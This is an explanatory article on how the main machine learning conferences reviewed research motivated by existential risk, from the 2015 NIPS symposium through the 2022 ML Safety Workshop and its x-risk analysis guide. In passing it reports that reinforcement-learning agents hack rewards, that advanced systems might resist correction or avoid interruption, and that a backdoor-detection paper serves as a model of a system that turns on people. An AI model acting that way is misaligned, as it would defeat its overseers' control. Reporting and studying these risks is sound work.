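# How machine learning conferences received research motivated by existential risk

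## What is existential-risk framing, and how do conferences decide what to accept?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into academic use in 2002, and later writers have applied it to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. Some machine learning researchers choose their research problems because they fear that people could permanently lose control of a very capable AI system. Like their colleagues, they publish mostly at conferences rather than in journals. The three most prestigious general conferences are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, or NIPS until 2018), the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

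Existential-risk framing means presenting a paper or workshop as a contribution to preventing such a catastrophe, whatever its technical content. It is narrower than AI safety, which is research on preventing harm from AI systems' failures or misuse. A method that stops a chatbot from leaking medical records is AI safety by most definitions, and researchers can justify it without mentioning extinction. Because researchers define AI safety differently, a count of safety papers is weak evidence of how many had an existential-risk framing.

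### Three ways a paper can carry the concern

An invented example is a paper on reward learning, which means working out what a person wants from their choices or demonstrations, so that no programmer has to write the goal as a formula. People watch pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and say which clip they prefer. A model trained on their answers predicts a score, called the reward, for any behavior, and the robot then learns to behave in ways that earn a high score. The paper's new idea is to ask about the pairs on which the model is least certain, which lets the robot perform as well as before with half as many questions.

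The introduction might end with one sentence saying that accurate reward learning matters because a powerful future system that had learned the wrong goal might do irreversible harm to humanity. This would be a passing mention, because the paper's algorithm, experiments and reduction in the number of questions asked don't depend on it.

The same authors could instead write a paper whose thesis is that a sufficiently capable system trained on an imperfect reward will resist correction, and that the outcome could be extinction. The robot experiment would only illustrate that thesis. Removing the references to the risk would leave hardly any paper, so a reviewer has to judge the argument about the risk itself.

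Authors may also be motivated by existential risk without mentioning it in their paper. They might write only about the cost of human labels and the reliability of household robots, and reviewers would see an ordinary reward-learning paper. Readers would learn of the motive from a blog post or a grant application, if at all. Such a paper has no existential-risk framing, so its reviews are not evidence of how reviewers respond to that framing. It still belongs in any estimate of how much research motivated by existential risk reached the conferences.

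A passing mention is an example of speculative motivation, a reason for doing research that rests on systems or harms nobody has yet observed. Reviewers often object to speculative motivation. Authors can respond by reframing, which means changing the paper's stated motivation, vocabulary or claims while keeping most of its technical content. In the invented paper, deleting one sentence would turn the passing mention into an unstated concern.

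### A submission's path through the main track

The main track is a conference's competitive, fully reviewed program, and its papers appear in the proceedings, the permanent published record. If the authors send the version with the passing mention to NeurIPS, they pick a subject area and, under the 2026 handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), a contribution type. Most papers go in as "general". Work on systems that do not exist yet might suit the "concept and feasibility" type, which is for high-risk, high-reward ideas with preliminary results, but the organizers warn that they expect the bar there to be high.

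Next, potential reviewers bid on the papers they would like to read. Many conferences run peer review and publish some or all of the reviews on OpenReview, a website that also matches papers to reviewers automatically. ICLR reviewers bid based on abstracts, so a reference to extinction in the abstract could attract some reviewers and put off others before anyone has looked at the method. The importance of bids varies from year to year. In NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the chairs report that they relied less on bids, because of evidence that some participants were acting in bad faith, and more on automatic matching, which they think introduced noise of its own.

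Most papers get at least three reviews. ICML (2025) reported that over 99% of its submissions had that many when the author reply period opened. On the 2026 NeurIPS form, each reviewer summarizes the paper, lists its strengths and weaknesses, and rates its quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 to 4. Reviewers also give an overall score from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5.

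The sentence about humanity could cost the authors points in more than one place on this form. Under quality, reviewers consider whether evidence supports the paper's claims. Under significance, they consider whether other people are likely to use the results. The 2026 instructions from ICML separate these matters more sharply: reviewers are to assess technical soundness apart from impact. By the letter of those instructions, a reviewer who finds extinction far-fetched but has no quarrel with the robot experiment may mark down the paper's significance and should leave its soundness score alone. A paper with the risk as its thesis has no such protection, since the disputed claim is also the main claim. (ICML and NeurIPS have separate tracks for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting a new method or result.)

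An area chair, a senior reviewer responsible for a batch of papers, then weighs the reviews. At NeurIPS in 2026, the area chair writes an initial meta-review, which explains their recommendation, before the authors reply. In it, the area chair names the points that could change the outcome or warns that the problems look too large to fix. NeurIPS also asks area chairs to correct for biases they notice in the reviews, noting that "unfashionable subjects should be treated fairly but often aren't". The handbook doesn't list such subjects, but the instruction plainly could cover research on long-term risk.

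The authors now answer the reviews. At NeurIPS and ICML they can argue, clarify and report new results, but they cannot upload a new version of the paper at this stage. ICLR lets authors revise the paper, including its title and abstract, while the discussion is open, and the organizers compare the revision with the original file. An ICLR author can therefore remove a sentence about existential risk in response to a complaint, and both versions stay on record. At NeurIPS a similar edit has to wait until after acceptance, and the new title and abstract may not differ substantially from the old ones.

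The reviewers and area chair then confer without the authors, and the area chair writes a final meta-review. Scores guide the recommendation but don't determine it. ICML told authors in 2025 that the text of the reviews matters in the end, not the average score. A NeurIPS area chair who overrules unanimous reviewers has to justify the decision as thoroughly as a full review would. Senior area chairs compare decisions across area chairs, and the program chairs, who run the process, decide the difficult cases.

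### Workshops

A workshop is a one-day or two-day event attached to a conference. The organizers, usually a group of researchers, write a proposal some months ahead that gives the topic, likely speakers, schedule and intended audience. The conference's workshop chairs, generally with the help of reviewers, choose among the proposals based on the interest of the topic, the quality of the plan and the organizers' ability to carry it out. They also want a varied program. Because the chairs are judging an event and the community it would bring together, accepting a workshop does not certify any result presented there.

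Once the chairs accept a proposal, the organizers issue their own call for papers and recruit their own reviewers. Practice varies, but workshop papers tend to be short and often report unfinished work, and the reviews are lighter, commonly with no round of author replies. Organizers also pick reviewers who care about the topic. At a workshop on long-term AI risk, the invented paper's reviewers would already accept its motivating sentence as a reason to do research, whereas in the main track it might go to anyone who works on reward learning.

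Workshop papers earn less credit mainly because most workshops have no proceedings, so the conferences' own rules treat these papers as not yet published. NIPS's *Author and Submission Instructions* (2013) already allowed authors to submit work presented at a workshop without proceedings, and NeurIPS and ICLR still allow it. ICLR's rules for 2027 also restrict authors who have only workshop papers. To qualify as a reviewer under the reciprocal reviewing rule, an author needs an accepted publication at one of a list of conferences and journals, and an author may join at most one submission on which nobody qualifies. Hiring and promotion committees in the field also give most weight to main-track papers.

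In its first years, ICLR ran a "workshop track" for papers alongside its conference track. *Welcome to ICLR 2016!* (Larochelle, 2016) reports 80 conference-track papers and 108 workshop-track papers for that year. An "ICLR 2016 workshop paper" may therefore come from that track rather than from an independent, themed workshop.

### Which reviews are public

The NIPS organizers announced in their *Reviewer Instructions* for 2013 that they would publish anonymous reviews of accepted papers, and the blog post *Make the Best Peer Reviews Public* (2015) confirms that reviews and author replies were online for 2013 and 2014. For 2018, NIPS promised to publish meta-reviews as well. The conference moved its reviewing to OpenReview in 2021 and gave authors whose papers were rejected two weeks after the decision to opt in to publication. In *NeurIPS 2021*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021)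 describe this policy as a compromise that spares junior researchers public criticism and gives authors a way to expose faults in the review process.

ICML began making reviews public much later. In 2025, its organizers described public reviews as "new this year", which implies that reviews from earlier ICML conferences stayed private.

ICLR has been the most open of the three. It used OpenReview for reviewing in 2013, according to *Open Scholarship and Peer Review*. For 2016 the conference track moved to another system, CMT, where ICLR still published the reviews without reviewers' names, but people needed an account to access the public comment pages. By 2017 ICLR was back on OpenReview, and any visitor could open a paper and comment on it. Under the guides for ICLR 2026 and 2027, rejected papers stay online with their reviews, as do papers withdrawn after the submission deadline, with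 the authors' names attached.

| Conference | Accepted papers | Rejected papers | Withdrawn papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS, 2013 to 2018 | Reviews public | Closed | Closed |
| NeurIPS, from 2021 | Reviews, meta-reviews and author replies public | Public only if the authors opt in | Closed |
| ICML, before 2025 | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| ICML, from 2025 | Reviews and author replies public | Public only if the authors opt in | Closed |
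| ICLR, from 2017 | Reviews and discussion public | Reviews and discussion public | Paper stays public if withdrawn after the deadline |

Public review pages can leave out much of how a decision was made. NIPS (2016) posted four reviews of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on reward learning in which a robot has to infer a person's goal while the two act together. The reviewers asked for experiments on real data, clearer proofs and an earlier motivating example. Each review has a confidence rating, but the page has no scores for the paper and no meta-review, so readers can learn what the reviewers disliked but not how close the paper came to rejection. Beygelzimer and colleagues promised reviewers that their internal discussions would stay confidential even after the decisions. A reviewer who knows that the review will be public may save a blunt remark about doomsday scenarios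 for those discussions.

### What the public record leaves out

The gap is easiest to see for NeurIPS 2021. Paper Copilot's *neurips 2021 statistics*, a third-party tally, lists 9,122 submissions and 2,334 acceptances. Only 133 rejected papers are public, about 2% of those that were not accepted. Roughly 6,650 submissions, or 73% of the total, have no public reviews. Accepted papers therefore make up 95% of the papers with public reviews, though the conference accepted only 26% of submissions.

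The 133 are also unlikely to be typical rejections. Authors have the most reason to opt in when they think the reviewers made a mistake, and at least one of these papers had an average score of 7.3, well above the accepted papers' mean of 6.45. An author who believed a good paper was rejected out of hostility to existential risk might opt in as a protest, but the record would not include similar cases where the author simply submitted the paper elsewhere.

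For *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks*, Yang, Li and Liu (2026) collected every position paper with accessible reviews from the two conferences. Their ICML set had 73 accepted papers and 23 rejected ones, but they warn readers not to treat such proportions as acceptance rates, because withdrawn papers and those that the organizers rejected without review are not public. They add that withdrawal may depend on the kind of claim a paper makes. If authors who get scornful reviews for existential-risk framing withdraw more often than others, the public reviews from NeurIPS and ICML will make its reception look kinder than it was.

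ICLR offers the best evidence on rejection because reviews of its rejected papers stay online. These records do not show the choices authors make before they submit. Some may avoid ICLR because a rejected submission stays online under their names, and others may remove mentions of existential risk before reviewers see the paper. Rejected workshop proposals are harder to trace because conferences list the workshops they accept but seldom name those they reject.

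## What place did workshops give long-term risk before 2022?

Researchers who cared about long-term AI risk helped run a series of events at NIPS, ICML and ICLR between 2015 and 2021. Participants at several of them discussed human-level AI, machines that might avoid shutdown and the difficulty of giving a machine the right goal. But in the official descriptions, the organizers wrote about societal impact, reliability, alignment, safety or cooperation. The words "extinction" and "existential risk" do not appear in the descriptions of the five main events, and in one call for papers "existential risk" appears only as part of a sponsor's name.

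### Human-level AI at NIPS in 2015

The earliest of these events was Osborne, Weller and Shanahan's *Algorithms Among Us*, a symposium at NIPS on December 10, 2015. Symposia were longer sessions on subjects of wide interest, and the conference chose three that year. CSER's *NIPS 2015* (2015), a page from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, gives the description and timetable. The organizers asked machine learning researchers to think about the effects of their work on privacy, military robotics, employment and liability. They added that the field would become a victim of the public debate, as they thought genetic engineering had, unless it took part.

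On the timetable, three of the four and a half hours of sessions dealt with long-term issues, which the description does not mention. An hour and a half on near-term issues was followed by an hour on whether and when anyone would build human-level AI. After dinner there were two more hours on the long term, with a talk by Nick Bostrom, a talk by Percy Liang of Stanford on how hard it is to specify what an AI system should do, and a panel on what research would be worth starting early if human-level AI is going to arrive.

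The panelists disagreed about whether that subject deserved attention yet. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, had already compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. At the symposium he replaced Mars with the star system Alpha Centauri, according to Krakovna's *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (2015). Ng argued that predictions more than five years ahead are useless because nobody can forecast that far. Murray Shanahan replied that if the future is completely uncertain beyond five years, nobody can rule out general AI in 20. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized" and proposed work on specific problems, such as keeping a system's goals stable, making it safe to interrupt and containing it during tests.

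Ng also said he was glad others were studying such questions, though he did not want to spend his own time on them. Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, concluded that the participants disagreed mostly about when to start safety research, not whether to do it. Both accounts come from people at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from new technology. FLI co-sponsored the symposium, and Krakovna and Conn helped organize it, so they had some reason to emphasize agreement. An attendee with no such role welcomed the large crowd in the diary *NIPS 2015 by the day* (2015), but saw an element of "self preservation" in it, since researchers wanted the public to keep thinking well of machine learning.

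The symposium is good evidence that many people at NIPS wanted to hear the argument, but it shows little about how the conference received research, because the program had only talks and panels, with no paper review.

### Two calls for papers on reliability

Researchers could submit papers to "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild", a workshop that ran at ICML in New York in June 2016 and again at NIPS in Barcelona that December. Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang of Stanford and Adrian Weller of Cambridge organized both editions. Their co-organizers at ICML were Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, and Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of smarter-than-human AI. At NIPS they were Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley and David Duvenaud of Toronto.

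The ICML and NIPS calls for papers are close enough in structure to compare line by line. Steinhardt posted the ICML call in April 2016 and the NIPS call that September, both titled *CfP*.

| | ICML call | NIPS call |
|---|---|---|
| Headings | Robustness, adaptation, monitoring | Robustness, awareness, adaptation, value learning, monitoring |
| Example applications | Autonomous driving, automated surgical assistants | Self-driving cars, automated surgical assistants |
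| Future systems | "robust and beneficial in the long run" | Systems on "a scale where human monitoring becomes difficult or infeasible" |
| Objectives | Acting under "uncertainty about the loss function" | Whether a system "reflects the values of the humans who use it" |
| Human control | Tools for people "to meaningfully intervene when problems arise" | "If things go wrong, what tools can help?" |

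A researcher on self-driving cars could have addressed nearly every question in either call. A car has to recognize weather that was absent from its training data, signal that its predictions have become unreliable, and slow down. The same questions apply to a far more capable system in unfamiliar circumstances, where one mistake might be irreversible. Human monitoring could become infeasible because a taxi company has more cars than its staff can watch, or because people can no longer tell whether a system's decisions are good. The organizers did not say which problem they had in mind, and people working on either could submit.

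Between April and September, the phrase "beneficial in the long run" disappeared, but the interest in objectives grew. In the ICML call, objectives took up half a sentence under adaptation, about a system that is unsure of its loss function, the measure of error that training is supposed to reduce. In the NIPS call, value learning had its own heading, with questions about how to learn what people want and how a system should act while still uncertain. This is the same problem as reward learning, which Hadfield-Menell was working on at the time as a co-author of *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

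NeurIPS's official abstract for the December workshop, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, listed robustness, awareness, adaptation and monitoring but not value learning, so people who read only the conference program would not have known that the call included it. The organizers may have written the abstract before they settled on the call, or shortened it for space, so the omission doesn't show that anyone objected to the topic.

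Some of the organizers used stronger language elsewhere. Two months after the ICML workshop, Taylor and Critch co-wrote slides for another workshop, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016). Their stated goal was to know how to train "smarter-than-human AI systems" to do large, useful tasks, and they assumed that artificial general intelligence might arrive soon. MIRI's *Colloquium Series on Robust and Beneficial AI (CSRBAI)*, also from 2016, had a week on specifying preferences, a topic close to value learning. MIRI explained the problem by saying that highly capable systems may find unexpected ways to pursue a goal.

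Taylor and Critch therefore helped issue a milder text for ICML than the one they wrote under their own names. ICML might still have accepted a more explicit one. Four of the six ICML organizers came from universities and may have simply preferred the milder wording, which may also have helped attract enough submissions to fill a day. The organizers didn't hide the connection to existential risk. At the foot of the NIPS call, they thanked the Center for the Study of Existential Risk, the Leverhulme Center for the Future of Intelligence, and the Open Philanthropy Project, which funded research on the risks of advanced AI.

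### Near-term and long-term work at NIPS 2016

*AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016* (Krakovna, 2016), an account of the whole conference published by FLI, separates near-term from long-term safety. Krakovna placed a symposium on machine learning and the law and a workshop on interpretable models in the near-term group. She wrote that the reliability workshop "also covered long-term problems", which suggests that it addressed both. In such accounts, "long-term" refers to the safety of much more advanced systems. This is broader than existential risk, since an advanced system could also fail in ways that fall well short of extinction.

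Krakovna listed six papers as relevant to long-term safety. Three came from the reliability workshop, two from the main conference and one from a workshop on deep reinforcement learning. In one of the reliability papers, Stuart Armstrong and Jan Leike studied an agent that earns reward while still learning what the reward is, which can give it an incentive to manipulate the learning. Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell looked at the drawbacks of making a robot too compliant when a person may want to switch it off. Zachary Lipton and colleagues addressed a more familiar engineering problem, in which an agent that has learned to avoid disasters stops encountering them, forgets what they look like and eventually repeats them. To prevent this, they had a separate model estimate how likely a situation is to lead to catastrophe within a certain number of steps.

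Krakovna listed the papers she found relevant and did not claim that all the authors shared her motive. Lipton's problem, for example, matters for any robot that can break. The workshop as a whole was broader than her list. Martin Zinkevich gave an invited talk called *Rules for Reliable Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, 2016), and according to NeurIPS's listing, the panel discussed the question *What are the challenges to making machine learning reliable in practice?*

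CSER, a co-sponsor, described all 29 of the workshop's papers as work in AI safety and said that such workshops "embed safety in the wider field, and provide a publication venue". By that description, the workshop was partly meant to be broad. Because of that breadth, the figure of 29 does not show how many papers had a long-term motive. Krakovna's three highlights do not show this either, because she was choosing examples, not classifying the whole program.

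Some related work was presented at workshops that weren't labeled as safety workshops. NeurIPS's *NIPS 2016 Workshop Book* (2016) includes a paper by David Krueger, Owain Evans, Leike and John Salvatier about agents that are penalized each time they observe their rewards. They presented it at a workshop on interactive machine learning, alongside papers on image labeling and teaching robots. A year later, Krueger helped organize a workshop on aligned AI, where Evans and Leike spoke.

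### Alignment and safety in the titles

The reliability workshop had one more edition, at ICML in 2017. ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* kept robustness, awareness and adaptation as the main headings and again gave self-driving cars and surgical assistants as examples. That December, Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Duvenaud, Krueger and Anca Dragan ran a workshop at NIPS under a new name. The Future of Life Institute's *Deep Safety* (2017) describes it as a "more long-term-focused version" of the earlier series.

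The workshop's new name was "Aligned Artificial Intelligence". In their abstract, Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and colleagues compared AI systems with employees and other human agents whose incentives differ from those of the people they serve. They pointed out that reinforcement learning agents already "hack" their reward functions, collecting a high score without doing what the designer wanted. Value learning, one of five headings in the 2016 call, was now the first of three central challenges. The other two were engineering reliable systems and coping with the limited information and reasoning of machines and users. The only reference to the future was a remark that satisfying answers become crucial "as AI capabilities develop".

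The speakers themselves connected their work to long-term risk. Ian Goodfellow's talk, *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI*, was about adversarial examples, inputs with changes that cause a model to make a confident mistake. In the near term, an attacker could use one to fool a car's vision system. Goodfellow argued that an advanced agent could produce the same failure without an attacker. If people train a model to score the agent's behavior, an agent that searches hard for high scores may find behavior that the model rates highly by mistake. Making the agent cautious when it is uncertain does not solve this, because the model can be completely confident in a wrong score.

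Gillian Hadfield approached the same difficulty through economics. Contracts are incomplete because nobody can foresee every contingency or define every term precisely, and the parties exploit the gaps. Designers of reward functions face both problems, possibly in a worse form, because machines lack some common sense that the parties to a contract share. Her talk, like Goodfellow's, drew on an established research area and did not depend on predicting when advanced AI would arrive.

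FLI concluded from the 2017 conference that near-term safety was mainstream and long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream". FLI was an advocate, so its impression is weak evidence by itself, but there was some support for it outside the workshop. Pieter Abbeel ended his keynote to the main conference by asking how to align AI systems' values with ours, given that "at some point, they might be smarter than us".

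In 2019, ICLR replaced its single track for workshop papers with themed workshops. One of them was "Safe Machine Learning: Specification, Robustness, and Assurance", or SafeML. Krakovna co-organized it, and Garriga-Alonso (2019) gave the *Opening remarks*. The organizers were more direct about the future than those of the reliability workshops. They wrote in ICLR's *Safe Machine Learning* that they expected many existing problems to get worse as systems became more advanced, and they explicitly aimed to bring together people working on near-term and long-term safety. The topics included fairness in hiring and lending, as well as interruptibility, because an agent may learn to avoid human interruptions if they reduce its reward.

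SafeML is also the only event in this period for which an organizer published a breakdown of papers by topic. In *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, Krakovna (2019) classified five of the 35 accepted papers, or 14%, as long-term safety or value alignment. Another 14 were about adversarial examples, and the remaining 16 covered interpretability, fairness, privacy and similar subjects. Around 100 people attended.

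Two of the five long-term papers reported small experiments. Krueger and colleagues examined an agent that can make its task easier by changing the situations it faces. For example, a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee could wake the owner early every morning. Ryan Carey altered three standard test environments so that the reward the agent saw differed from the one it should have been pursuing. He found that a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from a set of good actions instead of always taking the best-looking one, exploited the difference less and earned more of the true reward than an ordinary agent. In another of the five papers, Jack Clark and Hadfield proposed that private companies regulate AI developers under government oversight.

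Krakovna attributed the mix of accepted papers to the mix of submissions, and noted that half of the near-term submissions were about adversarial examples. She did not report how many submissions were long-term papers, so their acceptance rate can't be calculated from her figures, and their small share doesn't show that reviewers turned such work away.

Speakers at the panels also said that near-term and long-term safety problems are often similar, but that a solution for current systems may not be general enough to help with value alignment. Grouping the two under one heading can bring long-term researchers an audience and reviewers, though the papers under it may not address their concern.

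### Existential safety and cooperative AI in 2020

In the preface to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Critch and Krueger, two of the workshop organizers, wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. The claim covers only documents that set out research problems, and they acknowledged a large informal literature on the subject. The agendas they reviewed included *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014) and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016).

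Critch and Krueger suggested four reasons for the gap:

- Existential safety involves so many present and future people that it is a hard objective for a single researcher.
- Computer scientists had no custom of writing about the possible harms of their work.
- Most relevant research also applies to smaller problems, and researchers use those to explain it because they are more concrete.
- The idea first became popular through science fiction, and sensational media coverage put some academics off.

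They offered these as possible causes and did not test them. The point about concreteness fits the workshop calls well, since they repeatedly mention cars and surgery. An author may find a car crash easier to explain, without any hostility being involved. Embarrassment about science fiction could lead to the same wording. There is a hint of that embarrassment in the attendee's 2015 diary, which contains a complaint about sensationalism over "scary killer robots of the future". We can't tell the two explanations apart from the calls alone.

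Many of the report's 29 research directions would have suited SafeML, including transparency, preference learning and ways to shut a system down or hand over control. Critch and Krueger presented them as contributions to human survival. They also wrote several chapters on situations with many people or many AI systems. Six months later, that subject got its own NeurIPS workshop, which presented it very differently.

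That workshop, on cooperative AI, took place in December 2020. Its nine organizers were Thore Graepel, Yoram Bachrach and Kate Larson of DeepMind, Allan Dafoe of Oxford, Gillian Hadfield of Toronto, Sarit Kraus of Bar-Ilan University, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Vincent Conitzer and Dario Amodei. On the workshop page (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020), they described cooperation as a problem at every scale, from highway driving to disarmament and pandemic preparedness, and asked how machines could help. They invited papers on negotiation, trust, communication between agents and market design. The political scientist James Fearon spoke about designing games as well as playing them, Peter Stone about robots that join a team without prior coordination, and William Isaac about fairness. Rohin Shah gave a short talk on the advantages of having a system assist a person rather than learn a reward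 first.

On the workshop's separate site, the Cooperative AI Foundation (2020) lists exclusion, collusion and coercion as possible downsides of cooperative skills, but not loss of human control. Amodei had been the lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, so a historian who classified workshops by their organizers' interests might count this one as concerned with long-term risk. However, its stated purpose had no existential-risk framing. The workshop returned in 2021, and *NEURIPS 2021 WORKSHOP* (2021) describes it as the second in an annual series.

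The word "safety" in a workshop's title also did not necessarily indicate interest in long-term risk. *Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems*, written by Chen, Xie and colleagues for their 2021 ICLR workshop, explained safety in terms of constraints that a system must satisfy, such as that an autonomous car should not hit pedestrians.

### Refused proposals

The conferences seldom name the workshop proposals they reject, so the list of events on long-term risk may be short because the workshop chairs turned others down or because hardly anyone proposed them. The list therefore can't establish that the subject was marginal. It also can't establish that the chairs would have welcomed a proposal about extinction, because none of the five main events was described as being about that.

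## How did existential risk enter workshop programmes openly from 2022?

At NeurIPS in December 2022, the organizers of a workshop on machine learning safety offered $50,000 to authors who explained how their research related to existential risk. They announced it as the first workshop at a top machine learning conference, as far as they knew, to emphasize and explicitly discuss existential risks. The term appeared in the prize rules but not in the workshop's official description, and none of the main events before 2022 had used it in their official descriptions either.

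### The ML Safety Workshop

Dan Hendrycks, Victoria Krakovna, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt and Nicholas Carlini ran the workshop online on December 9. Steinhardt had helped organize the reliability workshops of 2016, and Krakovna had helped organize SafeML in 2019. Hendrycks also co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research on catastrophic AI risks and tries to bring more people into the field. The center's *CAIS Field Building* lists the workshop as a past project.

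NeurIPS accepted 63 of the 106 workshop proposals it received that year, as Sedghi, Lin and colleagues reported in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops* (2022). Of these, 48 took place in person and 15, including this one, online. The workshop chairs accepted this workshop while rejecting about two in five proposals, so they evidently did not consider its subject disqualifying. But proposals are private, and this workshop's may have been as mild as the abstract the organizers wrote for the conference program.

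In that abstract, on NeurIPS's *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety*, the organizers wrote that "long-term and long-tail safety risks will grow in importance". Long-tail risks are rare but severe. They invited work in four areas:

- Robustness, which means keeping a system reliable under attack or in very unusual situations.
- Monitoring, which covers detecting anomalies and misuse, and finding functions that nobody meant a model to have.
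- Alignment, or building models that represent human values that are hard to specify, and that pursue them safely.
- Systemic safety, which is the use of machine learning against wider problems, such as cyberattacks or poor decisions by public officials.

Researchers who had never thought about extinction could submit papers under any of the four headings. The organizers described these headings more broadly in their own announcement. They wrote that monitoring might help people understand an advanced system's goals, and that alignment included preventing agents from adopting unintended subgoals and making them willing to accept correction.

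The ML Safety Newsletter, which the center publishes, advertised $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for papers that discussed how they related to reducing "catastrophic or existential risks from AI". Adding "catastrophic" widened the offer to disasters that humanity would survive. According to an earlier issue, the newsletter was meant to be "palatable" to the broader machine learning community, which may explain the choice. The organizers therefore used slightly softer language for newsletter readers than for people already worried about AI, and much softer language in the conference program.

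### Was it the first?

The organizers limited their claim to explicit discussion in workshops at top machine learning conferences, and each limit excludes a possible predecessor. Nick Bostrom had spoken at NIPS in 2015, but at a symposium rather than a workshop, and the SafeML organizers had included long-term safety in their 2019 description without mentioning existential risk.

Two other workshops took place earlier in 2022, both at broad AI conferences rather than machine learning ones. SafeAI (2022) met online in February and March as part of the AAAI conference. Its organizers included Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, and their opening slides gave the aim of covering "short-term and long-term" perspectives along with ethical and legal issues. AISafety (2022), held in Vienna that July with the IJCAI-ECAI conference,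 came closer to the idea of lost control. Its organizers wrote that safety mattered more as humans were "progressively ruled out from the decision/control loop". They related this concern, which also applies to a factory robot, to the limits of traditional safety engineering.

The claim still holds after these comparisons, mainly because of the word "explicitly". A speaker at an earlier workshop could easily have talked about extinction without it appearing in any program. The 2022 workshop would also fail a test based only on its official description, but it had a new written rule that let authors win money for discussing existential risk in a paper.

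### What an existential-risk analysis contains

To win a prize from that half of the money, authors had to engage with existing arguments for existential risk or with strategies for reducing it. A few months earlier, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) had written a guide to this kind of analysis, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They observed that existential risk motivated much safety research but that the literature had no "grounded discussion" of it. They acknowledged that the hazards were speculative, and noted that some estimates at the time put the probability of existential catastrophe over the next century at a single-digit percentage. They drew their vocabulary from industries that already manage dangerous systems.

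They began with a rough equation:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs mean only that the three factors interact. A chemical company can use a less dangerous substance (lower hazard), build its plant far from homes (lower exposure) or give its workers protective clothing (lower vulnerability). Hendrycks and Mazeika assigned the workshop's four research areas to the same factors. Alignment makes the AI system less hazardous, monitoring reduces exposure, robustness reduces vulnerability, and systemic safety can affect all three. In a longer version of the equation, they divided the result by people's ability to cope. If people lost control of a powerful system, that ability might be zero, and the risk would have no upper limit.

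A researcher who studies manipulated images can use this equation to say which part of the risk the work addresses. But the equation comes with no numbers, so the researcher can't use it to show that the work greatly reduces the risk.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also explained why small gains in reliability might matter. They counted reliability in "nines", so a 90% success rate is one nine and 99.99% is four. Each additional nine makes failure ten times less likely. In a simplified model where catastrophes occur at random at a constant rate, it also makes the average time until one occurs ten times longer. Many engineers could reasonably stop at 99.9%, but the next nine is still worth pursuing if a single failure would be permanent.

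Authors can claim a "diffuse" effect, such as making a safety feature cheaper, and do not have to show that their method would prevent a particular disaster. Hendrycks and Mazeika thought that requiring this would reflect a misunderstanding of accidents in complex systems, where competition, cost and an organization's attitude to safety all contribute. Their view of accidents is sensible, but accepting diffuse effects also makes a connection to existential risk easy to claim, because most research on reliability makes some safety feature better or cheaper.

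Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice on capabilities is more demanding. They asked researchers to measure how a new technique affects both safety and general capabilities, because it may improve a safety score by making the whole model more capable, and a more capable model may also be more dangerous. The inventor of an anomaly detector, for example, would report how well it spots unusual images and whether the same technique raises accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. Ideally, the detector would improve and the accuracy would stay about the same. Some researchers reply that they need more capable models to study long-term problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika answered that many safety problems could already be studied, and that the rest of the field would advance capabilities anyway.

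The guide's appendix has an "x-risk sheet" with 15 questions, seven to answer in writing and eight with boxes to check. The table gives possible answers to eight of the 15 questions for the invented reward-learning paper, whose method halves the number of clips people have to compare.

| Question on the sheet | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| How does the work reduce existential risk? | A powerful system that learned the wrong goal might do irreversible harm, and better reward learning makes that less likely. |
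| Direct effects | It reduces proxy misspecification, in which a system pursues a faulty stand-in for what people want. |
| Diffuse effects | It makes a safety feature cheaper, because people have to compare fewer clips. |
| What is at stake? | An AI system that runs hospitals could learn to improve its recorded results at patients' expense. |
| Does it depend on human reliability? | Yes. People have to judge the clips correctly. |
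| Does it improve safety more than capabilities? | This is hard to show, because cheaper feedback helps to train a robot for any task. |
| How could it hasten the risk? | Companies could use the savings to build more capable agents sooner. |
| Does it serve general goals such as efficiency or sequential decision making? | Yes, both. |

The reward-learning paper does rather badly on this part of the sheet, although its subject had been central to the alignment workshop of 2017. Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that learning users' preferences can amount to making a model more capable, since users prefer smarter models. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it, does better in one of their examples. It lowers accuracy on ordinary images and makes training more expensive, so people are unlikely to mistake it for a general advance. They added that no single answer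 settles whether a paper is relevant, so the reward-learning paper could still qualify.

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five published papers, two of which they had co-written. For the other three, they explained the relevance to existential risk on other researchers' behalf. One of these three presented a method for detecting a hidden trigger that makes a neural network misbehave. They treated a network with such a trigger as a small-scale version of an advanced system that behaves well until it suddenly turns on people, and conceded that the work might be irrelevant if real hidden behavior looks very different.

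### Who spoke and what won

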